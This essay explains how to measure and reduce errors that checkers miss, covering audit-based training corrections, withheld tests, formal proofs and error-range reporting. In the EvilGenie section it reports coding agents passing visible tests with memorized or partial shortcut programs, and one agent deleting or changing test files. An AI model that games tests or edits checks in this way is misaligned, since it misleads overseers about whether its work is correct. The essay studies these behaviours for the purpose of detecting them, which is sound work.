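Let G again be the probability of a correct response and H the probability of a wrong one that the checker accepts. Ordinary training adjusts the model in the direction that raises G + H fastest. Researchers can use the accepted responses that audits identify as wrong to calculate a second direction, which makes those responses rarer. Moving in that direction can also make correct responses rarer, because the same parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) produce both. In a simulation with a simpler model, this uncorrected method at first lowered both G and H.

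The solution, which Moya and colleagues call projected audit correction, is to remove the part of the second direction that would change G + H. The adjustment then leaves the growth of total acceptance unchanged, so any reduction in H must produce an equal increase in G.

The correction also has to be strong enough to overcome the pressure that the checker's rewards create. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the audits cover all the wrong responses and remain effective throughout training, then after time t

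q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + [D / (4λκ)] (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effectively it reduces errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure toward accepted errors. The influence of the starting share fades, leaving a limit of D / (4λκ). Doubling λ halves this limit if D and κ stay the same.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task described earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but acceptable to the checker, and 40% were unacceptable.

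| Training | Correct responses to new prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker's rewards only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

The improvement is very large, but the audits in this experiment were never wrong because a program could check every digit. Human experts would label some wrong responses as correct, and the correction could make those errors more common.

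Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also be expensive. If training produced a million of them, experts would have to grade 250,000. With a smaller random sample, updates still move the model in the right direction on average. But if experts grade only 1% of responses, each error they find counts as 100, so a single update can easily push the model the wrong way. Old audits may also stop being useful as the model changes and starts making different errors.

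### Waiting for failures

Later outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer noticed, as interval cancers do in breast screening. If a program charges a customer twice or a forecast turns out to be wrong, that is evidence of an error however convincing the output looked to the reviewers who approved it.

Suppose a batch contains 40 wrong outputs, and half of them will eventually cause a failure that someone notices, after an average of six months. If a share s of N errors can surface and the average delay is τ, the expected number that have surfaced by time t is

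Ns(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

In the example, this gives about 8 errors after three months, 17 after a year and nearly 20 after two years. The count then levels off, although 20 errors remain. By then the developer may also have replaced the model, so the count would describe a product nobody uses any more.

Many software errors cause no obvious failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that shows one customer another customer's invoice may run for years without crashing.

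Outcomes also become less informative if developers train on them. Customer complaints, for example, may then fall faster than errors. A directly measurable outcome, such as whether a payment reached the right account, is therefore better evidence than a satisfaction score.

### Tests that the model never sees

Software developers can withhold some tests and run them only after a model has finished its work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave AI agents difficult programming problems and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents that these existed. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published percentages, for 145 problems with clear requirements. A shortcut here means a program that contains memorized answers or solves only part of the problem.

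| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the visible tests | 70 | 114 | 92 |
| Shortcuts that failed a withheld test | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcuts that passed every test | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempts that failed a withheld test | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Among programs that passed the visible tests, the withheld tests caught five of the eight known shortcuts. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Gemini also deleted or changed test files in several cases, but its programs were correct, so the withheld tests correctly passed them.

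The three shortcuts that passed everything exploited a weakness in the original collection of tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the withheld tests from the same collection, so those tests had the same weakness. For example, a program that always answers zero for large inputs will usually pass if zero is the right answer to most of the large test cases. If a shortcut fails on 5% of the cases in a collection, it has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly withheld tests (0.95^10). Withholding 100 tests would cut that chance to less than 1%, but withholding more tests would not help if the shortcut passed every case in the collection.

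AI judges that read the programs did better. On the problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues concluded that withheld tests added little. This may be because a list of memorized answers is easy to see in a program's code. But the problems yielded only 12 confirmed cases in total, which excludes most shortcuts that both the judges and the tests missed.

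Withheld tests lose their value if developers keep consulting them. A team that revises its training whenever the withheld score falls is selecting for models that pass those tests, even if no model ever sees them. New tests written by different people avoid both this problem and the gaps shared by tests that the same people wrote.

### Proving that a kind of error is absent

A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

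Claude started from existing fuzz tests for parts of the libraries. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

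Testing can't provide this assurance. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 quintillion possible values. Trying all of them at the rate the fuzzer AFL achieved in Böhme's image-library experiment would take about 400 million years.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs, far more than anyone could review. But nobody needs to read them, because the proof checker Rocq verifies every step. A model that learns to write proofs that pass this check isn't learning to hide errors, provided that the checker works and the statement being proved is the right one.

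People still have to review the statement being proved, and they can miss errors in it. A proof that a sorting program never crashes doesn't show that it puts names in the right order. A model that chooses its own statement could also choose one that is easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, but their argument follows from the fact that a proof establishes only its own statement, under its own assumptions.

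A formal proof can miss bugs outside what it covers, as the compression program lean-zip shows. AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also have this property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how Claude tested lean-zip with about 106 million fuzzing runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

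One error was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash it. The other error was in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proofs, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The proofs depended on the assumption that this software worked correctly.

Symbolic Software (2026) criticizes the developers of a formally verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an underlying layer. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) recommends that developers explain exactly what they have verified, against which specification, and under which assumptions.

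The Anthropic and Theorem proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET lists faults involving multiple threads, dynamically linked code and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. In some cases Claude patched bugs before proving the property, so those proofs don't apply to older copies still in use. The 123 libraries exclude programs for which Claude could not complete a proof, so they aren't a random sample and their results can't be used to estimate how common errors are in other software.

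### Reporting a range

None of these checks covers every error, so the estimate should usually be a range. It should begin with a definition of an error and the standard that reviewers applied, because changing only the checkers' instructions more than tripled the measured error rate in the study of AI-written clinical notes.

The stage of review also matters. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of software vulnerabilities found by Claude defines "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has assessed it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports 23,019 candidates from 281 projects by May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726.

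If the firms judged correctly, those projects contained at least 1,726 vulnerabilities. Applying the firms' 90.8% confirmation rate to all the candidates gives about 20,900, but that estimate is reliable only if the reviewed candidates were typical. Neither figure includes vulnerabilities that Claude failed to notice.

The next step is to show how the estimate depends on errors that no reviewer can see. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, two reviewers correctly rejected 36 between them and approved 964, and the overlap formula gave a total of 40 wrong outputs. That estimate covers only errors the reviewers had some chance of finding. If a share h of all wrong outputs contain errors that are invisible to them, the total is

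40 / (1 − h).

| Assumed hidden share | Total wrong outputs | Missed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 53 | 17 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 80 | 44 | 4.6% |
| 75% | 160 | 124 | 12.9% |

The total is four times as high in the last row as in the first, but the number missed is 31 times as high, because reviewers found the same 36 wrong outputs in every row. Chance matters much less than the hidden share. The usual 95% interval for the estimate of 40 is 36 to 45, while raising the hidden share from 25% to 50% adds 27 wrong outputs.

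The 36 confirmed errors are a lower bound on the total number of errors. Reviewers rejected all 36 outputs, so the lower bound on missed errors is zero until someone confirms an error in an accepted output.

An independent audit can raise that bound and make some rows of the table unlikely. Suppose experts re-grade a random 200 of the 964 accepted outputs and confirm that six are wrong. Then at least six accepted outputs are wrong, and the best estimate for all 964 is 29. Allowing for chance, the number is probably between 10 and 60, which corresponds to a hidden share of about 13% to 58%, so the first and last rows of the table are unlikely. If the experts also miss some errors, the hidden share could be even larger.

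A hidden share measured on one model may not apply to the next. In the earlier example, which had 100 errors both before and after training, the overlap formula gave 91 before and 39 after. To correct those estimates, the hidden share would have to be 9% before training and 61% after, even though the reviewers were the same.

A company can also use the table in reverse, starting from the highest error rate it will accept. If its limit for the 964 outputs is 2%, it can tolerate about 19 missed errors, which corresponds to a hidden share of about 28%. The example audit is compatible with shares above and below 28%, so the company would need a larger audit before it could say the batch meets its limit.
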